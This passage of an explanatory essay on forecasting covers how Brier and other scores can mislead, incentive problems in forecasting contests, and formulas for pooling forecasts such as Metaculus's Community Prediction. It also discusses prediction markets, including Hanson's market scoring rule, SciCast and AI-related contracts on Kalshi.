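Judging forecasters by calibration alone can also penalise useful forecasts. Paleka and colleagues imagine forecasting each of 100 cardinals' chances of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to the rest. Since 20% of the favourites win rather than the predicted 10%, the second forecaster is less well calibrated, although their forecasts are clearly more useful. Their Brier score is better, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

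### Comparing scores from different questions

A Brier score of 0.10 can be excellent on one set of questions and poor on another. A forecaster who knows only that events of some type happen with frequency b, and always reports b, expects a score of b(1 − b). This score is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time.

Paleka and colleagues give the example of a test with 50 questions about coin flips and 50 about rare events. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.25 on the coin flips and averages 0.125 overall. Another forecaster knows nothing about the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin flips, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster has the lower, and therefore better, score, even if people most need to know about the rare events.

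*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven AI models and found that differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores, while differences between models accounted for only 0.5%. Seven models are too few to estimate the models' share precisely, and the paper includes a warning against applying the result to forecasting leaderboards in general. Still, the result suggests that an average score may depend far more on the choice of questions than on the forecaster.

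Scores also depend on how far ahead the forecasts were made. An analysis found lower log scores on Metaculus's AI questions than on its numeric and date questions overall, but Muehlbacher objected that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site.

The best way to make forecasters' scores comparable is to have everyone answer the same questions at the same time. Metaculus's "spot" scores come close to this by counting only the forecasts standing at one moment, normally when the Community Prediction is revealed. When people answer different questions, a relative score can remove much of the difference in difficulty. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the Brier score of a local crowd, the median of the previous 11 forecasts from different people, from each forecast's own Brier score.

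ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters, estimates each question's difficulty from the scores of all the systems. It subtracts this difficulty from a system's Brier score and adds back an average difficulty, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes. Since March 2026 the ForecastBench leaderboard has shown each system's average adjusted score, B, as 100 × (1 − √B), so 0.25 becomes 50 and 0.16 becomes 60.

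A relative score depends on who else is forecasting. A peer score of +10 is harder to earn among Metaculus's Pro Forecasters than among casual visitors. Relative scores also can't reveal an error that every forecaster shares. Detecting one requires a score with a fixed reference point, such as the baseline score.

### Luck, prizes and exaggeration

Even when forecasters answer the same questions, the best score may come from luck. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares a forecaster whose probabilities are 10 percentage points off with one who knows the true probabilities. The weaker forecaster has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. When Metaculus tried ranking users by average peer score, the top-ranked users had each answered fewer than five questions. For users with fewer than 40 questions, it now adds scores of 0 until they reach 40.

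Luck also gives contestants a reason to exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two people compete for one prize on one question. One believes the chance of Yes is 80%, and the other believes it is 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the answer is No, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports more than 90% and the other stays honest, she wins if the answer is Yes, which she thinks has an 80% chance. She has this incentive even under a proper scoring rule, because she wants the top score rather than a high average.

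The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, told the organisers that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries and searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a long contest doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose one contestant knows that each event has a 90% chance and everyone else says 50%. With 32 or more events, she is more likely to win by reporting 70% throughout than by reporting 90%, because this protects her lead against bad luck. But they also show that two contestants stay roughly honest when both think they could win and neither knows much about the other's forecasts.

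Entrants can take a bolder gamble when the answers to many questions depend on a common cause. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a contest about US politics in 2025 that closes before the 2024 election. An entrant can pick an election winner and answer every question as if that result were certain. This strategy fails badly half the time but gives a much better chance of first place than honest forecasts do. A contest about AI has a similar weakness because many of its questions depend on how fast the technology improves.

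*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) criticised Metaculus's tournaments for rewarding distorted forecasts and discouraging people from sharing information. It also found that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule wasn't proper. Metaculus changed its prize formula in March 2024. Each forecaster's share of the prize money is now proportional to the square of their total peer score, or zero if that total is negative.

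Metaculus calls this "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions, which seems right for skilled forecasters. The expected value of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so risky forecasts still bring some benefit. But the variance grows in proportion to the number of independent questions, while the squared average grows with the square of that number, so the benefit soon becomes relatively small. This doesn't happen when the questions all depend on one thing. Metaculus gives less weight to highly correlated questions, which should help if somebody notices the correlation. Forecasters may still be reluctant to share information, because peer scores add up to zero and a helpful comment can improve a rival's forecast.

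Witkowski and colleagues prove that a forecasting contest that picks its winner without using chance cannot always make honest reporting the strictly best strategy. They propose holding a lottery for each question, with better odds for more accurate forecasters. The prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. In a short contest, though, the best forecaster could lose by chance.

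### Early rewards and distant questions

Forecasters may also care about when they get their points. Suppose someone gives an AI milestone a 20% chance of happening this year and a 20% chance of happening next year, and values points this year 50% more than points next year. They may get their points early if the question resolves Yes, but must wait until the end of next year if it resolves No. Under the Brier score, this person does best by reporting about 45% rather than the 40% they believe, according to a formula in *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026). The zeros Metaculus assigns after an early resolution correct the weight of each day's forecast, but don't change a forecaster's preference for earlier points.

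Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect in the forecasts of 202 active Metaculus users. They compared 775 questions that resolve on a fixed date with 798 that could resolve Yes early, and adjusted for differences in topic. Events that happened 70% of the time received forecasts of about 70% on the fixed-date questions and 79% on those that could resolve early. This suggests that forecasts on questions like "Will AI do this by 2028?" may be too high, but the evidence is indirect because only about 3% of the forecasts on questions that could resolve early concerned AI.

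The cause of this pattern is less certain. People might overestimate how soon things will change. Hoga and Lehmann think a cognitive bias is an unlikely cause, because forecasts are too low when a question asks whether an event will *not* happen. However, a general tendency to expect too much change would also make those forecasts too low.

They favour asking whether an event will happen by a fixed date and awarding points only on that date. This removes the advantage of an early Yes resolution, but a forecaster may still win public praise when an event comes early. Platforms could instead award more points for later resolutions or correct the forecasts afterwards, but they would need to know how impatient forecasters are or how much forecasters misreport.

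None of this gives people much reason to work hard on a question that may take decades to resolve. In Hoga and Lehmann's data, the median forecast horizon was 118 days, and they expect the distortion to be larger over longer periods. Metaculus ranks forecasters separately on long-running and short-running questions, which in principle rewards long-range forecasting, but forecasters get the reward only after a question resolves.

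## Combining many forecasts into one

Suppose five people give probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 80% that an AI model will pass a benchmark threshold by the end of next year. Common formulas for combining these forecasts give results from 26% to 36%. The best formula depends on what the forecasters know and how much of their information they share.

### Four ways to pool five forecasts

The mean of the five forecasts is 36%, and the median, or middle forecast, is 30%.

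Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No, p/(1 − p). The five forecasts have odds of 0.111, 0.25, 0.429, 0.667 and 4. Their geometric mean is the fifth root of their product, about 0.502, which converts back to a probability of 0.502/1.502, or 33.4%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this method "logarithmic pooling". It uses "linear pooling" for the ordinary mean.

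Extremizing moves the combined forecast away from 50%. One way is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With an exponent of 1.5, the odds fall from 0.502 to 0.355 and the forecast falls from 33.4% to 26.2%. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) gives the general formula, in which α is the exponent and N is the number of forecasters:

combined forecast = sigmoid[(α/N) × Σ logit(pᵢ)]

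Here logit(p) is ln[p/(1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds, and the sigmoid function turns log odds back into a probability. Setting α to 1 gives the geometric mean of odds.

| Method | Combined forecast | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 36.0% | 0.410 | 0.130 |
| Median | 30.0% | 0.490 | 0.090 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 33.4% | 0.444 | 0.112 |
| Extremized, exponent 1.5 | 26.2% | 0.544 | 0.069 |
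| Average of the five people's own scores | – | 0.468 | 0.188 |

One question can't show which formula is best, because the extremized forecast scores best if the answer is No and worst if it is Yes.

The formulas differ most when someone is nearly certain. If the lowest forecast changes from 10% to 0.1%, the mean falls only from 36% to 34% and the median stays at 30%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 33% to 16%. That large drop is reasonable if the forecaster has inside information, but harmful if they moved the slider carelessly. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* therefore recommends the geometric mean of odds for experts' overall views, and the median when the data contain badly calibrated outliers that nobody can remove.

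The same guide recommends the mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. For instance, someone might make one estimate of when transformative AI will arrive if it comes from methods like today's, and another if it comes from emulated minds. If the two assumptions are equally likely and cover all possibilities, the rules of probability require the mean of the two estimates.

The geometric mean of odds suits people who each interpret evidence correctly. Suppose all five forecasters read a report and agree that it doubles the odds of Yes. Their geometric mean rises to 50.1%, whether they update their own forecasts first or someone updates the pooled forecast. The ordinary mean gives 48.7% if they update their own forecasts first, but 52.9% if someone updates the pooled 36% directly.

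*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* has an example in which the mean loses information. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. Suppose one expert has almost ruled out Bed 1 and another has almost ruled out Bed 2, and each gives 49.98% to each of the other two beds. Together they have good evidence for Bed 3, but the mean gives it only 49.98%. Logarithmic pooling gives it about 95%.

But averaging log odds can produce inconsistent forecasts, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows. For example, if exactly one of A, B and C will happen, three experts might each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log odds for each outcome separately gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97.5%. Averaging the probabilities gives each outcome a third. Rescaling the log-odds averages would make them add up to 100% here.

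Separate medians do worse in this example, at 25% each. This could matter for a set of questions about which company will have the leading AI model. Metaculus treats the questions in a group as independent even when only one of the outcomes can happen, and it doesn't force their Community Predictions to add up to 100%.

### The error of the mean

The mean has one guarantee that the other formulas lack: its Brier score is never worse than the forecasters' average Brier score. Let o be the outcome (1 for Yes and 0 for No), pᵢ each person's forecast, and m the mean. Each error can be split into two parts:

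pᵢ − o = (pᵢ − m) + (m − o)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the forecasters gives:

average of (pᵢ − o)² = average of (pᵢ − m)² + 2(m − o) × average of (pᵢ − m) + (m − o)²

The middle term is zero because the differences from a mean always add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives:

(m − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread. In the example, the spread is 0.0584. If the event occurs, the average squared error is 0.468, so the mean's squared error is 0.468 − 0.0584, or 0.4096. If it doesn't, the average is 0.188, so the mean's squared error is 0.188 − 0.0584, or 0.1296.

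This identity holds for any group, including one whose members share a bias or copy each other. However, it only compares the mean forecast with the average member. If the event occurs, the person who said 80% has a Brier score of 0.04 and easily beats the mean.

The median has no such guarantee. In the example, it scores 0.490 if the answer is Yes, which is worse than the average forecaster's 0.468. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't work for averages of log odds either. For instance, if two people say 1% and 50% and the event happens, their average Brier score is 0.615, but the geometric mean of their odds gives a forecast of 9%, which scores 0.826.

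The guarantee extends to numeric questions. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up squared errors across all possible values, and the identity applies at each value. So if a platform averages everyone's probability curves, the combined curve's CRPS can't be worse than the forecasters' average CRPS.

### When to extremize

Averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attribute this partly to the probability scale having ends. Someone who should say 98% can be too high by at most 2 percentage points but too low by far more, so random errors pull the average, but not the median, towards 50%.

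The other reason also applies to the median. A sensible forecaster stays cautious because she knows she lacks some of the relevant information, but other members of the group may have it. Suppose five people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies moving to 60%, or odds of 1.5. Someone who had all five pieces and knew they were independent would multiply the odds to get 1.5⁵, or 7.6, a probability of 88%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds would all still be 60%.

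In this case the right exponent for extremizing is 5. But if all five people had read the same article, the right answer would be 60% and the exponent should be 1. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) presents a statistical model in which the best amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which a platform usually doesn't know.

Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose five forecasters each start by giving an AI milestone a 10% chance, and each then sees a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies moving to 20%. Someone with all the evidence should say about 86%. Extremizing the pooled 20% with an exponent of 1.5 would lower it to 11%, because the formula pushes forecasts away from 50% rather than away from where the forecasters started. This seems a real danger for questions about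 unprecedented events, where people often start well below 50%.

Still, extremizing did well in the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested it on 69 geopolitical questions with more than 1,300 forecasters in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014). The extremized geometric mean of odds had better Brier scores than several widely used methods. Even without extremizing, the geometric mean of odds beat the mean and the median.

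*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that choosing an exponent risks fitting past data too closely. Unless a group was perfectly calibrated, some exponent would have improved its past forecasts, but it may not improve new ones.

Results from Metaculus support this concern. On 847 resolved yes/no questions, an exponent of 2.5 barely improved the Brier score of the geometric mean of odds, from 0.116 to 0.115, and worsened the log score from −0.370 to −0.386. An exponent of 1.5 improved the forecasts on more recent questions. But when a user repeatedly chose the exponent based on the previous 100 questions and applied it to later ones, the results over about 200 questions were nearly the same as without extremizing. The Metaculus crowd was clearly underconfident before 2020 but much less so afterwards, so a correction based on the early years would have been too strong.

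### How Metaculus calculates the Community Prediction

For a yes/no question, Metaculus calculates its main aggregate in four steps:

1. Keep only the latest forecast from each person.
2. Number the forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1.
3. Give forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718.
4. Sort the forecasts by probability and find the point where half of the total weight lies on each side.

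With five forecasters, the weights from oldest to newest are 9%, 14%, 19%, 25% and 32% of the total. If the forecasts in the example came in from lowest to highest, the Community Prediction is 40%. If they came in from highest to lowest, it is 20%. The ordinary median is 30% in both cases. (Metaculus's three-person example with Alex, Bailey and Cedar leaves these weights out.)

The effect is smaller but still considerable in a larger crowd. With 100 forecasters, the newest ten have about 43% of the weight. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that when there are already N forecasters, about √N people have to forecast or update to change the prediction substantially. The aim is to react to major changes in opinion without letting a few outliers move the prediction.

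The weights depend only on the order in which the forecasts were made. A forecast from last night and one from eight months ago get the same weight if each is the newest on its question. To limit stale forecasts, Metaculus by default withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. Forecasters can change this setting. On a question open for ten years, the default still lets a forecast stand for a year, which is a long time in AI.

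Metaculus also leaves bots out of its aggregates by default and labels any aggregate that includes them.

Giving newer forecasts more weight seems to matter more than the choice of formula. On the same 847 questions, it improved the median's Brier score from 0.134 to 0.121. Switching from the weighted median to a weighted geometric mean of odds improved the score only slightly more, to 0.116. These results seem to use the forecasts standing when each question closed, when the oldest could be badly out of date, so the weighting may help less earlier on.

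For numeric and date questions, Metaculus averages the forecasters' probability curves, using the same weights. If half of the weight is on a benchmark score near 60 and half on a score near 90, the combined curve has two peaks. Its median could be 75, a score that hardly anyone expects. When forecasters fall into two camps, the published median is a poor summary and the whole curve is more informative.

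### The retired Metaculus Prediction

For years Metaculus also calculated a more complicated aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction. It gave more weight to people with better records and then extremized the result.

*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, describes the reputation score behind these weights. New forecasters started at −0.5. Each time a question resolved, Metaculus updated each participant's score based on how many points they had earned compared with the others on that question. Someone who joined a question late could lose reputation even with a good forecast, because earlier forecasters had more time to collect points.

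The Metaculus Prediction was usually a little more accurate than the Community Prediction on yes/no questions. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives average Brier scores of 0.122 and 0.127, respectively, over the lifetime of all questions. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports 0.107 and 0.108.

The difference was larger on AI questions, but which aggregate did better depended on the type of question. Metaculus compared the two on 64 yes/no questions and 88 numeric or date questions about AI. The Metaculus Prediction did better on the yes/no questions, scoring 0.182 against 0.207 for the Community Prediction. The Community Prediction did better on the numeric and date questions, with a CRPS of 0.096 against 0.103. Peter Mühlbacher, one of the researchers, explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the numeric questions with the worst scores, and that extremizing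 had made this worse. The samples are small, but they suggest that extremizing, which corrects for excessive caution, can make forecasts worse when the crowd is already overconfident.

Metaculus stopped using the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, but its past values are still available in the Aggregation Explorer tool. Metaculus may have retired it partly because its overall advantage over a median was small, and a median is much easier to explain and check.

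*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) uses data from the Good Judgment Project to compare Bayesian networks, which model how several variables depend on one another, with logistic regression and with recalibrated aggregates. It recommends that later studies combine Bayesian networks with logistic regression and account for dependencies in the data. These dependencies can matter because forecasts from the same person or on the same question aren't independent evidence.

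No simple formula for combining forecasts has proved best. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* combined five runs of an AI forecaster on each question and found that averaging their log odds did not consistently beat averaging their probabilities.

### Why a crowd might beat an individual

The argument for crowds depends on forecasters having some relevant information. If everyone guessed at random, the combined forecast would be near 50%, which is better than most of the guesses but uninformative.

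A second premise is that the forecasters make different mistakes. Suppose their errors all have variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The error of the mean of N forecasts then has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]. If the errors are independent, 100 forecasters reduce the variance to 1% of σ². If the correlation is 0.5, recruiting more people soon helps little, because ten forecasters reduce the variance to 55% of σ² and 100 reduce it only to 50.5%.

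The forecasters must also not share a large bias, because averaging does not remove it. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) applied many aggregation methods to forecasts from geopolitical tournaments and separated three sources of improvement: less bias, less random noise, and better use of information. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, including prediction markets, also reduced bias and made better use of information.

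Even if all these premises are true, the whole crowd is preferable to a few excellent forecasters only if nobody can pick out a better small group in advance. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* tests this on up to 1,033 yes/no questions from Metaculus, each with at least 50 forecasters. For each question, it ranked the participants by their reputation before the question opened. It then calculated what the Community Prediction would have been with only the best 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 of them, and with everyone else.

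The five forecasters with the best reputation scores did worse on average than everyone else combined. The best 30 did better than everyone else on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but not on questions with more. No selected group clearly beat the full crowd, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters the selected groups did worse on average. Groups of randomly chosen forecasters did much worse than the best groups of the same size, so the reputation score measured some skill.

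Removing the people with the lowest reputation also made the aggregate slightly worse. New users started with a negative score, so this step may have removed mostly newcomers rather than bad forecasters.

The test was somewhat unfair to the small groups because it scored forecasts over the whole life of a question, and a crowd of 200 produces fresh forecasts more often than a group of ten. The selected people were also answering casually and didn't know they would be treated as a group. A paid team that discussed its forecasts and updated them every week might do better. In a 2014 study by Mannes covering 90 data sets, a selected crowd was slightly more accurate than the whole crowd, but the study measured accuracy by average absolute error, which isn't a proper score. I don't think either result settles whether a small team of AI specialists would be more accurate than a larger crowd.

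### Copying and shared sources

An objection to combining forecasts is that forecasters on a public platform aren't independent. They can see the current aggregate, and many read the same papers, newsletters and posts about AI.

The scoring system even rewards copying, because Metaculus gives a positive baseline score to any forecast that does better than chance. People can therefore expect to earn points by entering the number of a crowd with a good record. Copiers make an aggregate look better supported than it is and harder to move. If fifty people copy a median of 30% and ten people then learn something that justifies 70%, the unweighted median stays at 30%. Recency weighting helps in this case, but it also gives extra weight to new copiers.

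Metaculus's main protection against the Community Prediction influencing forecasters is to hide it when a question opens. Forecasters can also choose to hide it for themselves. But it is visible for most of the time a question is open, and forecasters can look at it before they update their predictions.

Another reply is that good forecasters treat the aggregate as evidence and add what they know, and that a platform can select such people by their records. Seeing the crowd's forecast reduces the spread, but the error identity shows that the aggregate can still improve if people's average error falls by more than the spread does. The Good Judgment Project found that forecasters were more accurate when they worked in teams and shared information. Sharing information therefore doesn't have to harm the result, although copying a number without its reasons adds nothing.

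The direct evidence on copying is limited. A commenter on *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* looked for herding among Metaculus users and found little sign of it, and any effect didn't seem to grow with the number of forecasters. Users strongly preferred multiples of 5, but they also chose the median unusually often, even when it wasn't a multiple of 5. Choosing the median so often looks like some copying, but forecasters who think carefully may also end up agreeing with the crowd. A platform could separate these explanations by hiding the aggregate from a random half of its users and comparing the two halves' forecasts.

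If forecasters all rely on the same mistaken estimate of how fast computing power will grow, their forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, even if the platform hides the aggregate from them. Choosing the best forecasters may not help, since they probably read the same sources as everyone else, only more closely. A platform could instead recruit people with different backgrounds, such as chip engineers, economists and policy specialists, and ask them for their reasons. If five people forecast 60%, their agreement justifies more confidence when each has a separate argument than when all five rely on one popular blog post.

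## Prediction markets and what a price means

A prediction market combines forecasts through trading instead of taking their median or average, as a poll does. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens, so its average payoff in dollars equals the event's probability. Traders can also buy No shares, which pay $1 if the event doesn't happen. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain from No shares whenever the Yes price is above 40 cents.

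The price depends on how much money traders have to bet as well as on what they believe. Suppose Dana has $300 and thinks an event has a 40% chance of happening, while Eli has $100 and thinks the chance is 80%. Both follow the Kelly rule, which sizes each bet so that the bettor's wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. At a price of m, a Kelly bettor with wealth w and belief p wants w(p − m)/[m(1 − m)] Yes shares, where a negative number means No shares. Demand for Yes and No shares is equal when m is the average belief weighted by wealth, which is (300 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.8)/400, or 50 cents. Dana then buys 120 No shares and Eli buys 120 Yes shares, for $60 each.

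If the event happens, Dana has $240 left and Eli has $160. If they then disagreed in the same way about another question, the price would be 56 cents. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, describe this shift as a strength of markets, because people who know more tend to gain money and therefore influence over prices. That process takes many resolved contracts, though, and a rich newcomer has a lot of influence from the first day.

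### Order books and automated market makers

Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, in which buyers list the prices they would pay, sellers list the prices they would accept, and a trade happens when two offers meet. If the best buying offer is 61 cents and the best selling offer is 66 cents, the site might display the midpoint, 63.5 cents, or the last trade. Someone who believes the probability is 64% wouldn't accept either offer, so the price doesn't show whether traders believe 62% or 65%. On a question with few traders, the gap might run from 40 to 70 cents, and the midpoint then means little. Laskey and colleagues note that in such a market even people with useful information may have no reason to trade.

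An automated market maker solves this problem by always offering to buy and sell. The economist Robin Hanson designed the best-known version, the logarithmic market scoring rule. For a Yes or No question, the software keeps track of how many Yes shares (y) and No shares (n) it has sold, and calculates a cost function:

C(y, n) = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. For a very small purchase, the price per Yes share is e^(y/b)/(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), which serves as the probability of Yes. The operator chooses b, which determines how much money it takes to move the price.

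Suppose b is $100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 50 cents and C is 100 × ln 2, or $69.31. A trader who wants to raise the price to 60 cents has to buy 40.55 Yes shares. This raises C to $91.63, so she pays $22.31, or about 55 cents a share. If the event happens, she receives $40.55 and makes a profit of $18.23. If it doesn't, she loses her $22.31.

Both results follow from a simpler formula: a trader who moves the probability of the actual outcome from p to x gains b ln(x/p). Here that is 100 × ln(0.6/0.5) if the event happens and 100 × ln(0.4/0.5) if it doesn't. The gain is b times the change in the log score, so the rule is proper, meaning that a trader expects to gain the most by moving the price to the probability she believes. If she believes 70%, she expects to gain $6.07 by moving the price from 50% to 60%, $8.23 by moving it to 70%, and $5.41 by moving it to 80%.

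The operator usually loses money, in effect paying for information, but the choice of b limits the loss in advance. When several people trade in turn, their gains add up to b ln(final price/first price), because the steps in between cancel out. With N possible answers that start out equally likely, the operator can lose at most b ln N, which is $69.31 in the example. If b were $1,000, the same move from 50% to 60% would cost $223, and the maximum loss would rise to $693.

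Atanasov and colleagues (2024) compared the two designs in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, an experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. The market that used Hanson's rule was more accurate than the order book, most clearly on questions with few traders. This suggests that an automated market maker would suit obscure AI questions, if someone is willing to cover its losses.

### SciCast

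The largest test of Hanson's rule on science and technology questions was SciCast, the IARPA-funded market at George Mason University. It grew out of DAGGRE, the university's market on world events. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) describes plans for about 1,000 questions at a time and 3,000 users a month, roughly ten times DAGGRE's numbers. The site opened on 30 November 2013 and began recruiting widely in January 2014. Its questions included whether Amazon would deliver a package by drone before the end of 2017, and when someone would demonstrate a working graphene nano-antenna.

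SciCast's users entered a new probability directly, and the software worked out the trade. They could also link questions so that a trade on one updated the others. Suppose one question is whether a government will fund a telescope, priced at 40%, and another is whether astronomers will make a certain discovery. The discovery is priced at 50% if the telescope is funded and 10% if it isn't, or 26% overall. If someone raises the price of funding to 70%, the price of the discovery rises to 38% without anybody trading on it.

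An astronomer could instead raise the chance of a discovery, if the telescope is funded, from 50% to 60%. If b is 100 points and the telescope gets its funding, she gains 18.23 points if there is a discovery and loses 22.31 if there isn't. Without funding, she neither gains nor loses. Her trade leaves the chance of funding at 40%, which is useful because she may know nothing about budgets. According to Laskey and colleagues, Hanson's rule is the only market scoring rule with this property.

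The difficulty is the number of possible combinations of answers. Twenty yes-or-no questions already have over a million, and SciCast had about 600 questions open at a time. SciCast used a Bayesian network, which stores only the direct links between questions. Users could add links themselves, but had to place a larger bet if a link made the calculations much harder.

People made little use of the links. Conditional forecasts usually made up less than 5% of the total, according to George Mason University's *SciCast Annual Report (2015)*. In April 2015 the team offered $16,000 in prizes to users who made at least a quarter of their forecasts conditional, and the daily number of conditional forecasts rose from 7 to 67. By late May SciCast had 494 links among 655 of its 1,275 questions, and the strongest link was between two questions that were accidental duplicates.

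IARPA's leaflet *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* reports that the programme had more than 10,000 scientists and engineers and more than 700 questions. The university's final count was over 11,000 registrations, but only about 5,000 people made a forecast, and most of them made only one or two. About 245 people answered the voluntary surveys, too few to tell how many of the rest were scientists or engineers. A quarter of those who answered had doctorates.

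The leaflet also reports that independent testing found SciCast exceeded current accuracy benchmarks by "up to 40%". It doesn't identify the benchmarks, and neither of the university's own main comparisons gives that figure. In those comparisons, SciCast did about 48% better than giving every possible answer the same probability, which is easy to beat, and 18% to 23% better than an unweighted average of its own users' estimates. The leaflet contrasts markets with averages of opinions, so the 40% may come from a favourable comparison with such an average, but this is a guess. The 40% is not a reliable measure of SciCast's general advantage over other forecasting methods.

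Even the lead of 18% to 23% is hard to interpret. SciCast's users could see the market price when they gave their estimates, which should have improved the average. But an unweighted average lacks the corrections that a good prediction poll applies, such as giving newer forecasts more weight. SciCast's average Brier score on Yes or No questions was 0.240, but the team added up the squared errors for both answers, so this equals 0.12 on the scale where a 50% forecast scores 0.25.

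Paying users for accuracy appeared to improve the market's forecasts a great deal. From November 2014 to March 2015, the team offered the 150 most accurate users a total of about $64,000 to spend at Amazon. It randomly split 366 questions into two halves and switched which half counted towards the prizes each month. Questions received nearly three times as many forecasts in the months when they counted, and each forecast improved the log score of the price about 15 times as much. Some of this gain may reflect timing, since users with news about a question had a reason to hold it until the question counted. The prizes also led some users to cheat by creating a second account and deliberately losing points to their main one.

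Twardy (2018), in *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets*, reports an average error of 0.3 for SciCast as a whole and 0.1 with prizes. But the team excluded questions that were unlikely to resolve by April 2015 from the prize experiment, so the prize questions were probably easier. The excluded long-term questions attracted few forecasts, though those forecasts tended to be informative.

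IARPA's funding ended in mid-2015. The team expected to reopen the site that autumn with a new sponsor, but it was still closed in January 2016, and by 2018 only a small demonstration remained.

### AI contracts on Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold

Today's markets are much larger than SciCast, but most of the money isn't in technology. In early 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* put sports at 81% of Kalshi's monthly trading and 37% of Polymarket's. The AI contracts are mostly about companies and their products. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026), from a Brazilian news site, lists several on Kalshi as they stood on 14 August:

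| Contract | Displayed chance | Amount traded |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI at the end of 2026 | Claude 66.2%, ChatGPT 14.5%, Grok 9.4% | $8.72 million |
| Anthropic releases Mythos to the public before 2027 | 17% | about $1.9 million |
| Google releases Gemini 3.5 Pro by the end of August | 27% | nearly $490,000 |
| First to list on the stock market, OpenAI or Anthropic | Anthropic 90%, OpenAI 13% | over $330,000 |

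The last row adds up to 103%, although only one company can list first. At those prices, a trader could buy No shares in both for 10 + 87 = 97 cents and be sure of getting at least $1 back. Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices can easily wipe out the 3-cent profit, so such small inconsistencies persist. Prices still respond to major news. In May the market price implied an 84% chance that OpenAI would list first, but the odds reversed after Anthropic filed confidential papers in June.

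Kalshi's largest AI contract defines "best AI" narrowly, by rank on the LM Arena leaderboard. LM Arena's users read two answers from unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. A statistical model, Bradley-Terry, turns the votes into a strength score for each model, with more credit for beating strong opponents. The 66.2% was therefore the market's estimate of the chance that an Anthropic model would lead this ranking on 31 December.

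That estimate doesn't measure the size of the lead, because the payout is the same however narrowly a company wins. It doesn't measure AI progress either, since one company would still come first if every model stopped improving. Nor does it reflect how many people use a product. ChatGPT's app passed a billion monthly users in May, according to Lance!, but its estimated chance of coming first was still 14.5%. A company's best model may also not be eligible in practice. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, and in June it temporarily withdrew its best general model, Claude Fable 5, after a US government order. Traders have to forecast such decisions as well as the technology.

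The $8.72 million total counts every trade, so a share that changes hands five times counts five times. Lance! describes people who buy Grok at 9 cents hoping to sell at 30 after a product launch, with no interest in who wins in December. Such trades can still make the price more accurate if the buyers predict the news correctly. But the total doesn't show how much money is at stake or how many people thought about the question. The August price also predates the release of GPT-6 Astra.

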